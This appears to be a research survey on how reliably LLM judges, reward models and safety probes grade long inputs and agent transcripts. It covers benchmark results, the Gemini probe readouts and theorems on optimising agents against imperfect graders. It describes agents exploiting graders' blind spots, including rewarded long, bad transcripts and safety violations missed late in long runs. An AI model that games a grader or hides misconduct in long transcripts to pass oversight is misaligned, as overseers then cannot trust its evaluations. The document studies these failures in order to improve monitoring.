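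Barbero and colleagues also compared two inputs that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that if the position signal fades with distance, the final states for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the inputs grow. Computers store these states with limited precision, so eventually the states become identical and the model gives the same output for both inputs. In Gemma 7B, an open model, the difference was near the precision limit after about 50 repeated digits, while varied digits delayed the effect. Most transcripts aren't this repetitive, so the theorem is more relevant to a log that ends in a long run of identical error lines, where the verdict depends on how many times the agent retried.

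An LLM judge that reasons in writing can partly avoid this bottleneck if it finds both passages and restates them before giving its verdict. A reward model that returns a score immediately cannot do this.

### Averages and maxima

Some graders score every token and then combine the scores. If 50 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 1 in a 500-token input but 0.0006 in a 900,000-token one. The maximum is 10 in both, so it doesn't dilute the evidence. However, it gives a long harmless input more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless 10-token window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is 0.05% for 500 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

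Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered both problems at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that uses the internal states of another model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect harmful requests. The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on short and very long ones, where a request could be buried in whole code repositories. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The main difference between the probes was the readout, the rule that turns many token scores into one:

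| Readout | Trained on long inputs | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | No | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted average | No | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted average | Yes | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Maximum over 10-token windows | No | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
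| Readout found by automated search | No | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Sum of single-token maxima, 20 heads | No | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |

An overall score can hide a failure on long inputs. Without long training data, the attention-weighted average probe missed almost nine in ten long harmful inputs, yet its overall error was only 3.53%. That figure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed harmful requests, and the probe raised no false alarms on long inputs.

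Training on long inputs fixed the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold, largely because the internal states for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The readout found by automated search came close with only short training data, reaching 2.53% compared with 2.38% for training on long inputs. Another redesigned readout reached 2.50%. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars, so the ranking of these three is uncertain. The difference from the original readout on long inputs is much too large to be noise.

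Taking a maximum alone was not enough. The last probe in the table caught every long harmful input but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, although its results on short inputs showed little sign of trouble. The more successful designs average over a short window before taking the maximum, or use other controls that the automated search found.

The study also tested Gemini models as prompted judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short harmful inputs and 55% of long ones, but the larger Flash and Pro models missed a slightly smaller share of long inputs than of short ones. So longer inputs don't make every judge worse, at least when the evidence is a single request.

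Long-range dependencies are harder for these readouts. A 10-token window around the rename in the library example doesn't include the ban. The probe could catch the breach only if the underlying model had already connected the rename to the ban and its internal states at that point reflected the connection. The probes also judged users' requests, not agents' work, so their success on long inputs doesn't show that a similar readout would work on agents' transcripts.

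### When the verdict itself goes wrong

A generative reward model, like an LLM judge, compares responses by writing an explanation and a verdict. Tang, Ji and colleagues found that the accuracy of such models dropped sharply on long inputs, and they identified two common kinds of failure in the output. In one, the model didn't follow the required format or gave a verdict that ignored the context. In the other, the explanation contradicted the verdict, for instance by favouring the response that the model then rejected. They illustrate both kinds, but their main analysis doesn't report how often each occurred.

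A format failure is different from a wrong preference, and its effect on the score depends on how the tester handles it. Counting unreadable outputs as errors can push accuracy on a two-way choice far below the 50% expected from guessing. Dropping them can make the grader look better on long transcripts than it is. If a grader produces a readable verdict on only 60 of 100 long transcripts and gets 48 of those right, its accuracy is 48% when unreadable outputs count as errors and 80% when they are dropped.

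Contradictions are harder to notice because agreement scores compare only the verdict with the human label. An output with the right verdict counts as a success even if its explanation supports the opposite choice. Tang, Ji and colleagues interpret the contradictions as a sign that the models retain some basic ability to judge long inputs. That is plausible when the explanation is correct, but a fluent explanation may be wrong.

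They first train the model on long examples in the correct format, then reward outputs in which the explanation and verdict agree. They also tried simpler ways of extending a model's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, either with YaRN or with ordinary fine-tuning on long examples. Both improved its results on long inputs but made it significantly worse on short ones, and at 128,000 tokens it showed a strong length bias. In this case a benchmark of short inputs did detect the change, but choosing a model by its scores would have favoured the original, which was worse on long inputs.

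### What explains the falls measured in graders

The softmax formula and the over-squashing bound are mathematical results, but their assumptions fit real models only loosely. Most of the evidence on dilution and position comes from language models that retrieve information, so applying it to graders is an inference. Studies of graders themselves have mostly measured the drop in accuracy on longer transcripts rather than its causes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), for example, found that on the longest quarter of transcripts in each of its datasets, models were 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate at judging steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points less accurate at finding the first error. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable, while one that didn't reason declined substantially.

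Longer transcripts also contain more to judge, so a fall in accuracy with length need not come from attention or position. *TRAJDEBUG* found that seven models' average accuracy at locating the critical error fell with transcript length in two existing datasets. Its annotators then marked every error they could find in 50 failed runs. They counted 381, or 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Each run had only one critical error, and the agent later repaired 205 of the other 331. A grader that picks the wrong step in a long run may have failed to use the early text, or it may have found a real error that was not the critical one.

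## How graders have scored when tested on long transcripts

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test graders on long inputs, and some test the same graders at several lengths. Their scores show that a grader's accuracy on short inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones. As inputs get longer, accuracy falls sharply for some graders and barely changes for others, and a few graders do better on the longest inputs. Part of this variation comes from how the benchmarks are designed and scored.

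### What the benchmarks test

Tang and colleagues published the benchmark Long-RewardBench with their LONGRM reward models. In its paired task, a grader reads a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and two answers, and picks the better answer. The questions, texts and reference answers come from existing long-context datasets. Language models wrote the answers to be graded, sometimes after the researchers had removed relevant documents or added distracting text. The researchers used automatic metrics to decide which answer was better. For summaries, they used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary.

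*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same group, uses a task closer to judging a transcript. A language model works through a long input in pieces and updates a written memory after each piece. The grader sees the original context, two records of these updates and their final results, and picks the better record. The researchers deliberately made one record worse, for example by hiding key information, adding noise or skipping updates.

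About 70% of the transcripts in Plan-RewardBench, the set of paired agent transcripts by Wang and colleagues used in earlier sections, are natural agent runs. The rest contain faults that the researchers inserted. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on long responses. The grader picks the best of four responses, or the better of two in mathematics. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, which covers research reports, scientific surveys and other long documents.

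| Benchmark | What the grader judges | Length in tokens | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-RewardBench | Answers about a long text | Up to 128,000 of context | Automatic metrics |
| MemoryRewardBench | Records of memory updates | 8,000 to 128,000 of context | Deliberate damage and answer checks |
| Plan-RewardBench | Agent transcripts | Up to 29,622 per transcript | LLM judges, with a human audit |
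| Long-form RewardBench | Long responses | About 3,000 per response on average | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro; answer checks for mathematics |
| LongJudgeBench | Long documents | About 9,250 per document on average | Experts |

None of the first four benchmarks relies mainly on human judgement. A metric based on overlapping words can rank a summary that copies the reference's phrasing above a more accurate one, so even a perfect grader might not reach 100%. When other models supply the labels, a grader can score well by sharing their biases, a problem that *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* calls circularity. GPT-4o can't have gained much from this in Long-form RewardBench, since it scored only 60.9% even though it had helped to label the benchmark.

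### How accuracy changes with length

Accuracy fell most sharply in a preliminary experiment on Long-RewardBench. Tang and colleagues tested four models on two tasks, single-document questions and synthetic long-form reasoning, in seven length bands with 150 cases each. Most of the models did well on cases under 1,000 tokens, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was right almost every time on the single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four models scored below 50%. None recovered consistently at greater lengths, and Llama-3.3-70B got every reasoning case wrong at 128,000 tokens.

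A score near 50% based on 150 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. A score of 45% is therefore consistent with guessing, but a fall from nearly 100% is much too large to be chance. Seven bands of 150 would take 1,050 single-document cases, and the finished benchmark contains 363, so the researchers either drew on a larger set or used some cases more than once. If they reused cases, the margins may be wider.

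Results on the full benchmark are less dramatic. Of the 12 graders that Tang and colleagues tested without their own training, nine scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been below 50% in both preliminary tasks at that length, scored 74.9%. The table shows some of these graders beside others from MemoryRewardBench, with scores rounded to whole percentages:

| Grader | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
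|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Long-RewardBench, pairs* | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| *MemoryRewardBench* | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 71% | 80% | 78% | 73% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72% | 69% | 75% | 75% | 63% |
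| Llama-3.3-70B | – | 65% | 58% | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 29% | 29% | 44% | 43% | 46% |

Graders' scores on MemoryRewardBench did not always fall as the input grew, although Tang and colleagues conclude that they did. Several graders did best at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B did much better at 128,000 than at 8,000. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 74.75%, and its scores in the shortest and longest length bands differed by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost 30 points, but its exact figures are doubtful because the paper gives its overall average as 57.6% in one place and 52.9% in another.

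The LLM judge Qwen-Plus had the best average across the seven splits of Plan-RewardBench, at 69.96%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that returns a score, averaged 69.21%. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens of input and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for judges that read both transcripts in one prompt, while reward models that score each transcript separately declined more smoothly.

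The result above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few cases. The longest single input in the benchmark is 29,622 tokens, so only a pair of transcripts can exceed 32,000. An average pair totals about 6,500 tokens, and only three of the seven splits contain transcripts long enough for a pair to reach 32,000. If 20 pairs reached that length, the margin of error around a score of 50% would be about 22 points. The comparison between the two types of grader is also uneven, because a judge reads both transcripts in a pair at once, which puts about twice as much text in its context as a reward model has when reading one.

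Counting turns instead of tokens gives almost the opposite result:

| Turns in the transcript | LLM judges | Reward models that return a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges were more accurate on transcripts with more than 30 turns than on those with five or fewer, while the reward models were close to chance on the longer ones. A tester could therefore conclude from this one benchmark that length hurts judges more than reward models, or the reverse, depending on how length is measured. AgentProcessBench, which also uses agent transcripts, found smaller but more consistent drops in accuracy on its longest ones.

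Huang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of lengths, a planted-error test. They had Gemini 2.5 respond to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a factual error or a harmful passage at a chosen place in one copy of each response, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in another copy. The topic and type of error therefore stayed the same as the length changed. GPT-4o's accuracy generally declined as responses grew, and it was lowest for errors in the middle. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was much less sensitive to length, but it detected errors near the end better than earlier ones.

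This is good evidence that length alone can reduce a judge's accuracy. But it covers only one judge and one reward model, and stops at 8,000 tokens. A grader can also recognise most of the errors from the passage that contains them, so the test doesn't measure how well a grader connects two distant passages.

### Whether short-input scores predict long-input scores

The table shows rank correlations between several pairs of tests, calculated from the benchmarks' published scores. The papers do not report these correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put graders in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, are widely used benchmarks of short responses.

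| Shorter test | Longer test | Graders | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-RewardBench at 4K | Long-RewardBench at 128K | 12 | 0.18 |
| RewardBench | Long-RewardBench at 128K | 12 | 0.40 |
| MemoryRewardBench at 8K | MemoryRewardBench at 128K | 12 | 0.78 |
| Plan-RewardBench, easy single-turn planning | Plan-RewardBench, hard multi-turn planning | 21 | 0.52 |
| RewardBench | Long-form RewardBench | 16 | 0.07 |
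| RewardBench 2 | Long-form RewardBench | 22 | 0.61 |

These figures are imprecise because they cover so few graders. The 95% interval around 0.18 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The values for Long-form RewardBench may also be low partly because Huang and colleagues list only the best-performing graders, and small differences decide the order when scores are similar.

Even so, some of the reversals are too large to be noise. Tang and colleagues report almost the same score for Qwen2.5-72B (84.1%) and Con-J-Qwen2-7B (84.4%) on the short RewardBench. At 128,000 tokens on Long-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.8% and Con-J scored 0.8%. Con-J has a native context limit of 32,000 tokens, so a poor score was to be expected. But graders that can't process the input don't explain the weak correlation between scores at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Without the three graders that scored below 1% at 128,000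 tokens, the correlation is −0.27.

Plan-RewardBench has a similar reversal between models with no such limit. On the easy single-turn split, where transcripts average about 1,200 tokens, GPT-5 came third of 21 graders with 83.9%. On the hard multi-turn split, where transcripts are much longer, it came 20th with 45.8%. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from fifth to 19th. The correlation between the two splits is 0.52, but it would be 0.85 without these two graders. The easy split therefore predicts the order of most graders well, but its scores don't show which ones will be exceptions.

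MemoryRewardBench has the strongest correlation, perhaps because every grader in it supports at least 128,000 tokens and its shortest band, at 8,000 tokens, is already long compared with ordinary preference data. But a strong correlation doesn't establish how accurate any one grader will be. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B scored almost the same at 8,000 tokens (65.4% and 64.9%), but at 128,000 they scored 35.8% and 58.5%.

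A grader's average score on a benchmark can still help predict its average performance on a similar job. Wang and colleagues had five graders choose among four attempts at each task from a separate function-calling benchmark. Choosing at random scored 49.3%, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus, the best grader on Plan-RewardBench, reached 55.1%, and the weakest of the five, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 49.4%. The other three fell between them, in nearly the same order as on Plan-RewardBench.

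### Scores below chance

A score of 0.8% on pairs can't be the result of guessing. Either the grader consistently prefers the worse answer, or most of its outputs contain no usable verdict. MemoryRewardBench counts such outputs as errors, and Tang and colleagues say this is why some scores fall below 50%.

This makes it possible to estimate how many outputs were unusable. If u is the share of unreadable outputs and a is the accuracy of the rest, the reported accuracy is

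A = (1 − u) × a

If a grader's readable verdicts are at least as accurate as guesses, the share of its outputs that were unreadable must lie between 1 − 2A and 1 − A, where A is its overall accuracy with unreadable outputs counted as wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B at 8,000 tokens, A is 0.289, so between 42% and 71% of its outputs were unreadable. For Llama-3.3-70B at 128,000 tokens, the range is 28% to 64%. The assumption could fail if a grader is biased towards the worse record, for example because it favours the longer one.

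When Huang and colleagues asked Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B to choose the best of four long responses, 68.8% of its outputs were invalid. It scored 25.1%, about the same as choosing at random. If both figures cover the same cases, the model was right about 80% of the time when it gave a valid answer. They attribute the invalid outputs to training only on pairs, which left the model unable to follow instructions for choosing among four. This explanation doesn't depend on the length of the responses.

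Ties can lower a grader's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% on Long-form RewardBench when it saw all the responses together and chose the best. It scored 40.8% when it marked each response separately, because it often gave several responses the same mark and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. The responses were identical in both tests, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from how the researchers asked the question. LongJudgeBench also counts a tie as an error when the experts had a preference.

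In deployment, an unreadable verdict is a failure, but it is less dangerous than a confident wrong one, which passes unnoticed. Software can detect an unreadable verdict and ask again or send the case to a person. A single accuracy figure counts both as errors, so a sharp drop on long inputs may exaggerate how badly the grader judges what it reads.

### Longer inputs are also different tasks

In most of these benchmarks, the mix of tasks changes with length. In Long-RewardBench, 60% of the 445 cases at 4,000 tokens are summaries or safety cases. At 128,000 tokens there are 265 cases, of which 45% are questions about a single document and none are about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.4% on pairs that test learning from examples and 37.9% on safety pairs, so a change in the mix could easily raise or lower its score by several points. This may explain part of its improvement at 128,000 tokens.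 The worse answers may also be easier to spot at that length, if the models that wrote them failed more obviously.

MemoryRewardBench publishes both the number of cases and each grader's accuracy for ten task settings, which is enough for a rough correction. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy in each setting at every length. The mix of settings alone would then produce these scores:

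| Length | Score expected from the mix | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | about 70% | 70.9% |
| 16K | about 78% | 79.7% |
| 32K | about 76% | 78.3% |
| 64K | about 75% | 73.4% |
| 128K | about 74% | 68.8% |

Most of the apparent improvement from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens comes from a change in the mix of settings. The setting with noise in the record, which was hard for every grader, makes up 24% of the cases at 8,000 tokens but only 9% at 16,000 and 128,000. Raw scores fall by 2 points from the shortest band to the longest, but by about 6 after adjusting for the mix. This adjusted decline is still uncertain because each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

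Graders' accuracy varied much more between settings than between lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the worse record 91.1% of the time when that record lacked essential information, but only 47.8% of the time when it contained noise. None of the 13 graders exceeded 57% in either noise setting. When Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the two records, graders tended to favour whichever came first if both led to a correct final answer, but their choices were stable if only one did.

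This matters for the library example, where the run ends with the bug fixed and the fault is in how the agent got there. A grader that relies on the outcome would have little evidence of the fault. But the noise scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the paper describes some of these pairs inconsistently. According to its main text, the researchers made the worse record by adding noise, but according to its appendix, they made it by removing incorrect updates. Doubtful labels could therefore explain some of the scores near 50%.

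LongJudgeBench, with expert labels, shows little connection between length and accuracy across its datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, scoring criteria or reference answers:

| Material | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 57.3% and 61.8% on two quality rankings |
| Research reports, existing dataset | 18,013 | 55.7% |
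| Research reports, new dataset | 10,131 | 37.6% |
| Clinical systematic reviews | 4,764 | 56.7% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 61.6% |
| Long chains of reasoning | 3,053 | 49.7% |

The judge did better on the surveys, by far the longest documents, than on the much shorter chains of reasoning. There, it had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a reference answer raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 78.8%. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, criteria and references together raised the average over all datasets except creative writing from 53.1% to 60.8%. Without either aid, having the model reason before its verdict lowered that average from 53.1% to 47.2%. In these data, the judge's task and the information it received mattered more than the length of the document.

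The turn counts from Plan-RewardBench probably reflect the same problem. Transcripts in which the tools are irrelevant or unavailable average 2.2 turns, so they dominate the shortest group, and most graders did poorly on them. Easy planning tasks are more common in the middle groups. The low scores on very short transcripts may therefore be due to the type of task rather than the length.

### What training on long inputs changes

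Tang and colleagues trained four graders, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. To get reliable labels, they selected the parts of a long text that mattered for the verdict and had strong models judge the answers using only those parts. They then put the remaining text back and kept the verdict, so no model had to judge the full-length input to label it. Training used fewer than 4 billion tokens and took up to 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

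| Grader | 4K, before and after | 32K, before and after | 128K, before and after | RewardBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% → 65.4% | 16.8% → 48.2% | 0.8% → 73.9% | 84.4% → 84.3% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% → 64.1% | 56.0% → 58.4% | 57.0% → 81.7% | 82.1% → 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% → 62.7% | 37.2% → 54.7% | 49.6% → 80.9% | 70.6% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% → 60.3% | 23.4% → 53.3% | 25.2% → 87.0% | 81.5% → 78.1% |

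Training can therefore improve how small graders perform on long inputs. The results are also the clearest evidence that short tests can miss changes in how a grader behaves on long inputs. Accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose by 25 to 73 points, while RewardBench scores moved by less than 4 points in either direction. Anyone choosing between the two versions of Qwen3-8B by RewardBench alone would have kept the untrained one, which was 62 points worse at the longest length.

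It is less clear how much better the graders became at judging. Between 69% and 97% of the gain at 128,000 tokens came from the first training stage, which teaches graders to follow the output format as well as to attend to the relevant text. At 8,000 tokens, the untrained graders scored between 48% and 58%, and the trained ones scored between 52% and 55%. The largest gains came where untrained graders had often scored well below chance, as we would expect if training mainly got them to produce usable verdicts again.

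The claim that these small graders match Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends on the overall score, which mixes pairs with rankings of two to four answers. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 43.9% and Con-J 43.7%, against 40.9% for Gemini. Tang and colleagues give 37.5% as the score for random choices, which assumes that a ranking counts only if the whole order is right. But they define the ranking score as the share of positions that are right. A random order gets a third of the positions right with three answers and a quarter with four, which would raise the random score to 43.4%. If the benchmark follows that definition, none of these graders was clearly better than chance overall, though the scores on pairs are unaffected.

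Another experiment tested whether the training was useful outside the benchmark. The researchers generated two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, had a grader choose one, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen answers. The model improved on LongBench, a separate set of long-document tasks, when the grader was the version of Con-J trained on long inputs. A conventional reward model trained on short inputs didn't guide the fine-tuning effectively.

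Some graders gain little from training on long data. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained graders on each group. Graders that wrote a verdict did better on Long-form RewardBench after training on longer responses, while reward models that returned a score did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. In the LONGRM study, score-returning reward models already had high accuracy on Long-RewardBench and gained only about 2 points from long training, possibly because a model that returns a number can't produce an unreadable verdict. On Plan-RewardBench, however, these reward models did much worse than judges on transcripts of more than 30 turns, so they may not be as stable on agent runs as they are on long documents and answers.

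### Long documents and long agent runs

Most of the evidence at 128,000 tokens comes from questions about documents, where the text is usually fixed and the question specifies what to look for. An agent transcript contains instructions that change, attempts that fail and claims that later steps contradict, and the grader has to notice which of these matter. MemoryRewardBench is closer to an agent transcript because its records change over time, but they are records of reading and writing rather than tool use. Its graders did worst on conversations.

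Plan-RewardBench has real tool calls and results, but its transcripts average only about 3,200 tokens. The longest is 29,622 tokens, about 40% of the length of the median agent run that Interlock reports. No benchmark in the first table tests graders on pairs of agent transcripts of ordinary length.

The errors Wang and colleagues describe are nonetheless similar to those in the library example. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. Judges also often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long transcript if many harmless and successful turns came before it. They sometimes rewarded pointless tool calls, or gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing anything. The paper doesn't measure how often each error occurred or how far apart the relevant passages were, so it can't show that distance caused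 the errors, and a judge may ignore a changed request as often after 500 tokens as after 5,000.

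## What happens when a grader is optimised against

The benchmarks in the previous section use a fixed set of transcripts. When a developer trains an agent against a grader, the agent produces the transcripts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. This changes the mix of transcripts, including the share that are long, but the held-out score was measured on the old mix.

Suppose that a grader misjudges 3% of short transcripts and 40% of long ones, and that 2% of the test set is long. Its error rate on the test set is 3.7%. If training leads the agent to produce long transcripts 60% of the time, the same grader's error rate rises to 25%. Even that figure may be too low, because it assumes that the agent's transcripts resemble test-set transcripts of similar length. Training favours transcripts that the grader wrongly scores highly, so the error rate can also rise among both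 short and long transcripts.

### How far an error rate can grow

Let P(t) be the probability of transcript t in the test data, and Q(t) its probability after training has changed the agent. Let e(t) be 1 if the grader misjudges t and 0 if it doesn't, so the measured error rate is ε = Σ P(t) e(t). If no transcript becomes more than C times as likely, meaning that Q(t) ≤ C × P(t) for every t, then

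new error rate = Σ Q(t) e(t) ≤ C × Σ P(t) e(t) = Cε

With ε = 1% and C = 50, the error rate can grow to 50%, but only if every misjudged transcript becomes 50 times as likely. Random changes in the agent would be very unlikely to do this, but optimisation tends to make transcripts more likely when the grader scores them too high. Transcripts that the grader scores too low become rarer, because the agent learns to avoid low scores.

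The ceiling E/w for a stratum is a special case of this bound. Looking only at a stratum with share w makes each transcript in it 1/w times as likely, so C = 1/w.

For long transcripts, C can be enormous, because a transcript's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and small changes multiply. If training makes each of 1,000 tokens that the agent writes just 1% more likely, the whole transcript becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and the bound is useless for any realistic ε. The real error rate may rise far less, since it depends on how much more likely the misjudged transcripts become as a group, but nobody knows in advance which transcripts those are.

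### Choosing the best of n attempts

Best-of-n selection is a mild form of optimisation that doesn't change the agent's weights. The agent makes n attempts at a task, and the grader picks the one it scores highest. The selected attempt can be transcript t only if at least one of the n attempts is t, which has a probability of at most n × P(t). So C is at most n.

Suppose that the grader wrongly gives top scores to 1% of attempts, independently of each other:

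| Attempts (n) | Chance that at least one has a wrong top score | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 64% |
| 256 | 92.4% | None |

If those scores are higher than the score of every correct attempt, the grader picks a bad attempt almost half the time when n is 64. The average would be lower if the mistakes were concentrated on a few tasks, because the grader picks only one attempt from each set, even if several bad attempts in it get top scores.

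*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of damage in graders that read whole transcripts of coding agents. Graders trained on fewer than 5,000 transcripts could pick worse solutions as the number of attempts grew. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar transcripts, since a single wrongly high score can spoil the selection. Graders trained on more data selected well. By choosing among 32 attempts, the final grader raised one coding model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, from 51.6% to 62.0%.

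### Two theorems about low test error

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low test error guarantees a good result after training. In its setting, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward model's data comes from a distribution D of state–action pairs. The model's error is the average gap, over D, between its reward and the true reward, divided by the true reward's range. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is 0 if it earns the highest possible true reward and 1 if it earns the lowest.

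An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error but the policy that maximises its scores has high regret. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution D safe, for an error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below L.

Their positive theorem concerns data that give every state–action pair some probability. For any L above zero, there is then an ε small enough to make D safe. As the error approaches zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one on every pair, because every pair carries some weight. They also give a sufficient value:

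ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (lowest probability in D) × L

Here R is the true reward, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and J is the expected total of discounted rewards. The first two factors together are at most 1/√2, so if the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and L is 10%, the error must be below 0.00000007. The formula is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

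Under the negative theorem, D is unsafe for a fixed ε if some policy has regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits together make up less than ε of D. This is because a reward model can give top scores to those pairs and match the true reward everywhere else. The reward model's error then stays below ε, even though the bad policy maximises the reward it assigns.

In some cases no data distribution is safe. If ε is 1% and there are at least 100 bad policies that share no state–action pairs, at least one of them covers no more than 1% of D, whatever D is. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri uses the example of a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many languages and styles, at least one of which will always be rare in the data.

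The theorems are compatible. For any given data, a low enough error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data, and no single error is low enough for all data. A developer's reported test error therefore does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

Suppose the developer accepts an error of 1%, and transcripts above 50,000 tokens make up 0.5% of the test data. Suppose also that each transcript counts as a single action, which is how Fluri and colleagues treat a chatbot's answers. If an agent can do badly while producing only these long transcripts, the negative theorem applies. A grader could give all of them the maximum score, judge every other transcript perfectly and pass the test. An agent that always writes long, bad transcripts could then get the highest score. Lowering the accepted error to just under 0.5% wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee depends on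 how rare the rarest transcript is, not on the total share of long ones.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes D unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model, and Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The theorems show that a low average error can't rule out a grader overrating long transcripts, but not that graders actually do so. The benchmarks give independent reasons for concern about long transcripts.

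### What regularisation changes

Developers usually penalise the agent for moving away from its starting model. The penalty is typically a weight λ times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(Q(t)/P(t)) over the new agent's transcripts, where P now describes the starting model. Fluri and colleagues proved versions of both theorems for regularised training. The positive one is weaker, guaranteeing only that with a low enough error the trained policy has lower regret than the starting one, if there was room to improve. The negative one still holds, but the bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data, by a factor that depends partly on λ.

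The paper also proves a negative result for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. If, for every prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability, then data drawn from that model are unsafe. A model that rarely misbehaves produces few examples of misbehaviour for a reward model to learn from, even though it sounds like a good place to start.

A KL penalty limits an average, which can stay small despite large changes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection. For n = 64 this is only about 3.2 nats, yet in the table above, best-of-64 selection raises the share of wrongly top-scored attempts from 1% to 47%.

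The penalty does limit C if the test transcripts come from the starting model and training finds the exact optimum. In that case,

C ≤ e^((highest score − lowest score)/λ)

With scores that span 4 points and a penalty weight of λ = 1, C is at most 55. But developers often choose much smaller weights. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001, and at that weight a score range of only 0.01 allows C to reach e^100. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the number of training steps probably restrains the agent more than such a small penalty does.

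### Accuracy before training and results after it

Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts how good a policy it produces. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model against each reward model, using either best-of-n selection or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty. They measured the result as a share of the improvement that the true reward would have produced.

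Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under PPO. A more accurate reward model therefore tends to produce a better policy, but models of similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. As optimisation continued, the true reward hardly fell in some pairs but fell clearly in others with similar accuracy.

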